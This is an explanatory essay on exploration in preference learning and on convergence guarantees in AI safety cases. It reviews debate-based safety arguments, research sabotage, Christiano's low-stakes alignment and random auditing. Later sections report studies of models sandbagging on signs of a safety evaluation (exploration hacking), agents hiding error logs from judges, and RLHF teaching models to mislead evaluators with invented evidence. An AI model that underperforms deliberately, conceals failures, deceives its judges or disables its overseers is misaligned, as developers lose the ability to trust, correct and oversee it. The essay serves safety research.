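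They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger version as the judge. Stronger optimism made the win rate against the starting model fluctuate more, but VPO still overtook online DPO later in training. VPO did better in direct comparisons when α was 0.1 than when it was 0.01.

In a larger test, they trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with one round of DPO and then three rounds of VPO. They split about 61,000 prompts among the four rounds, and a learned ranking model labelled the new answers. The DPO results below come from another paper. The win rates are from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a second benchmark, scored out of 10.

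| Round | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15.41% | 15.41% | 7.31 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO had the highest win rate of any round, but DPO had caught up by the second round. The theory would suggest the opposite pattern, with exploration hurting performance early and improving it later. On MT-Bench, however, VPO moved ahead in the last two rounds, by 0.07 and 0.15 points. Differences this small could easily come from details of training, especially as the DPO results are from separate experiments.

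Xiong and colleagues reported a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2.0, also starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. This was higher than many larger models, but the score alone does not show how much exploration contributed. In a preliminary test, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched versions of DPO without XPO's exploration bonus while using significantly less preference data. This result is closer to what the theory predicts, because the theory is mainly about how many comparisons a method needs.

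Three rounds are too few to show how regret grows. Benchmark scores also don't measure the penalised true reward, or whether the policy has found good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. A more direct test would use a simulated judge and prompts whose best answer is known but very unlikely under the reference policy. Researchers could then count how many comparisons each method needs before the policy gives that answer regularly.

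## What a convergence guarantee is worth in a safety argument

A regret bound limits the total reward lost, but before deploying an AI system, a developer also needs to know whether it could cause serious harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to draw a conclusion about harm from such a bound in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theirs covers an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside the company that built it. They focus on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. They wrote the sketch partly to find out which evidence is missing, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong version of the argument.

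### Where the debate argument needs convergence

People may be unable to grade research beyond their ability, so the training signal comes from a debate in which the model being trained plays both sides. One player, Alice, supports an answer with several subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then breaks down one of the subclaims in the same way, and this repeats until the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The verdict on that claim determines the players' rewards. If every claim has ten subclaims and the debate goes four levels deep, it needs one judgement instead of the 10,000 required to check the whole argument. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges gives the verdict, so debate also relies on a learned proxy.

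The argument that the agent is honest applies only if training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither player could expect to gain much by switching to any other policy. Training can stall before reaching one. Suppose Alice makes a false claim that one particular counterargument would expose, but Bob never tries it. Alice keeps winning with the false claim, and Bob never gets the reward that would teach him the counterargument. Neither player gains from a small change in policy, so training stops making progress.

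Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training, which would show only that training has settled. To support the claim that training can find the global equilibrium, they cite a proof that an algorithm can efficiently solve related games if it can list every strategy in a table, but a table of all possible arguments would be impossibly large. They say they have no good evidence that gradient descent will avoid getting stuck, and most of the convergence results that could apply to neural networks guarantee only a stationary point.

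Honesty also has to be a winning strategy at the equilibrium. In simpler forms of debate, a dishonest player can use an argument whose flaw is too hard for either player to find. Buhl and colleagues hope that Bob's probability estimates will make this a losing strategy. Their protocol gives useful answers only when small changes in those estimates don't change the final answer.

If all this works, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases. It could still get worse after deployment, either because it meets new kinds of task or because it was honest only during training. The developer therefore keeps using debates to evaluate every action and updates the model at regular intervals with the same reward. Any new misbehaviour that debate can detect then lowers the agent's reward, and training should make it rare again.

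### What a low error rate allows

An agent with an error rate of 0.1% still makes 1,000 errors in a million actions. The harm they do depends on where they occur. In the sketch, the agent works in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is reset. Buhl and colleagues assume that successful sabotage requires a certain number of bad actions within one such run.

Suppose that number is five, and the million actions consist of 10,000 runs of 100 actions each. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one run contains five or more is about 0.07%. But a strategic model with the same average error rate could sabotage 200 runs by putting five errors in each and making none in the rest.

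Buhl and colleagues recognise this danger and assume that every remaining error is as harmful as an adversary could make it. They propose calculating the expected number of bad actions in a run. In the example, this is 0.1, far below five, but that alone guarantees only that at most 2% of runs contain five errors. They reset the datacentre to stop the agent coordinating across runs, but note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

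The final paper must also pass several debates. If each debate independently missed a flaw 10% of the time, three debates would all miss it 0.1% of the time. But a flaw that exploits a weakness in the judge could get through all three.

Random testing can miss rare failures too. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a neural network learned to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 10 million samples. But most axes of its decision boundary were wrong, so it would still misclassify some points on the spheres, and an adversary who knew the boundary could find them.

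### When average performance is enough

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Christiano described a setting where good average behaviour is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people.

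Let ρ be the most value that one decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose no more than about

ρk√T

compared with an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. If a decision can cost at most $1 and k is 100, the limit after a million decisions is about $100,000, or 10 cents per decision, leaving out constants. After 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or 1 cent per decision. But if one decision could cost $1 billion, the limit after a million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is no protection at all.

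Christiano compares each decision with what an aligned model would have done, assuming that all later decisions are aligned. The total loss is the sum of these differences. If the developer could measure them exactly and the loss were convex, standard results would give the √T limit. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano argues less formally that when gradient descent fails to find the best model, this should hold back unaligned models as well as aligned ones. It is therefore fairer to compare with the best model that training can find, provided that aligned models are not much harder to find than unaligned ones.

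Buhl and colleagues add a term for errors that remain even when training has converged, giving a limit of about

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. With ε′ = 0.1%, the second term adds $1,000 after a million decisions and $100,000 after 100 million. It always averages a tenth of a cent per decision, however long training continues.

Low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a society whose safeguards allow only small changes, but where things deteriorate through thousands of steps that nobody understands. Average performance is enough here only if the reward reflects the harm each step does.

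To show that a deployment is low-stakes, the developer has to examine what the agent could do and how secure its environment is, both of which may change over time. Buhl and colleagues point out that continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to sabotage a project. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life. Addressing such hazards is a central purpose of safety cases in established safety-critical industries.

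### Whether retraining can keep up

Christiano had defended a similar view in 2018, in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. The exchange was in the comments on *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a summary of Christiano's plans. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes part of each side.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to learn a function that mostly matches the intended one but has "weird squiggles", which are inputs that look ordinary but make the network do something its developers didn't intend. Image classifiers already had this problem. Changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice could make a network misidentify it with great confidence. Yudkowsky argued that more computing power would not be enough to remove the squiggles. He also expected that a powerful system's own search for good outcomes would generate unusual inputs, and that the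 system would therefore run into the squiggles.

Christiano replied that the developer would train the model on those unusual inputs, and could retrain whenever the distribution changed, repeating the process until convergence. He thought the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks achieving a regret bound in practice, even without a proof.

Christiano agreed that retraining is not enough if a few failures would be too many, for instance if the model disables the system meant to correct it. For these cases, he hoped to train models to stay well clear of irreversible harm. He thought this might be easier than matching human intentions exactly, because the model could be very cautious about anything potentially catastrophic. His regret bound therefore answers Yudkowsky's objection only where developers can tolerate some failures. The harder disagreement is over whether training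 can reliably produce that safety margin.

Some later evidence from image recognition favours Christiano. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses work by Gaziv and colleagues, who trained classifiers to resist small changes to images. The team then searched for larger changes that still fooled the classifiers, and these also altered what people reported seeing in a brief glimpse. This suggests training had removed many of the differences between human and machine perception. However, the researchers knew the correct labels for their training images, whereas a developer may not know the correct judgement of a superhuman research plan. The experiment also showed that small, carefully chosen changes can mislead people.

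The FAQ lists worst-case guarantees among the most important open problems in Christiano's agenda. It describes a partial remedy in which an overseer thoroughly audits a random sample of actions and penalises subversion heavily. If the overseer audits 1% of actions, a penalty more than 99 times the gain from cheating makes cheating a net loss on average. The penalty would not deter an action that prevents the overseer from imposing it.

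### A model that withholds exploration

In an earlier example, a policy stopped giving the better of two answers because the reward model scored it too low. A capable model might also deliberately avoid high-reward outputs so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Judging more of the model's outputs does not help, because the judges never see the ones it withholds. The reward may also level off, as it does when training has converged.

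In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of resistance could survive reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on certain tasks, then rewarded them for doing well. On one coding benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the tests. A fine-tuned model did equally well in ordinary contexts but passed only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely improved the lower score when the fine-tuning had been strong, but raised it to two or three times its starting level when the fine-tuning had been weaker.

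Resistance was harder on tasks that gave partial credit, because attempts earned different scores and training could reinforce the higher-scoring ones even if none was fully correct.

The team could also detect and reverse the behaviour. Language models that monitored only the final answers could reliably distinguish the resistant models from less capable ones. Training on correct examples from a smaller model restored the coding ability within about 100 steps, but a developer may not have correct examples for research that people can't do themselves. The resistant models also reasoned openly about underperforming, and a model that had developed the behaviour on its own might be harder to catch.

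Jang and colleagues then tested leading models without fine-tuning them to resist. When told only that they were in training, the models rarely underperformed to avoid being changed. In another test, 12 models could find information about their supposed training in files. A language-model judge classified 17.9% of the 240 responses as exploration hacking when the files revealed the least, and 23.3% when they revealed the most. The researchers conclude that current models can reason about this strategy but don't naturally tend to act on it. The 17.9% figure is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, but the test involved no actual training, so it doesn't show that the models could have kept up the strategy under reinforcement learning.

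Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires evidence that the agent is not forgoing high rewards in this way. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice's policy and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, there were probably no strong counterarguments left for Bob to find. But her reward would also hardly fall if Bob were withholding strong counterarguments. As of May 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get reliable evidence of this kind, which they called a major gap.

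### When the costly evaluation is wrong

A model that explores fully and reaches the global optimum may still be optimising the wrong thing, because the judges can be mistaken. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones.

Some systematic mistakes occur because judges can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean a success or a concealed failure. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure −1, and the judge believes that 10% of empty logs conceal a failure. The judge then values an empty log at 0.8. An agent whose installation fails gets 0.8 for hiding the error and −1 for showing it, so training rewards concealment. Asking more people to judge the same log would not help,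 because they need other information, such as a direct check that the software works.

Judges can also be wrong when they have all the evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They had reliable correct answers for both tasks but did not use them as the reward. For the questions, they used reward models trained on human judgements, either of this task or of chatbot answers in general. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

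The team then paid 35 people to evaluate the answers and 10 programming students to evaluate the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. In all three experiments, RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their outputs more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
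|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general judgements | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Each question had two possible answers, so the evaluators in the first row did worse after RLHF than they would have by guessing at random. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the evaluators thought of.

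A more accurate proxy for these evaluators would not have solved the problem. For the programs, the reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated human judgement well, including its weaknesses.

These evaluators had little time, and the models were small by current standards. More careful judges would probably catch more errors, but a more capable model might produce errors that are harder to find. In the 2026 experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies learned to deceive a strong model acting as the judge, which suggests that the problem is not limited to people short of time.

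Debate is meant to help judges by having a second player point out what they would miss. In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a passage only the debaters could read. It had not shown this benefit when the judges had the same or nearly the same information. In AI research, a judge may have all the data and still be unable to tell whether a conclusion follows from it.
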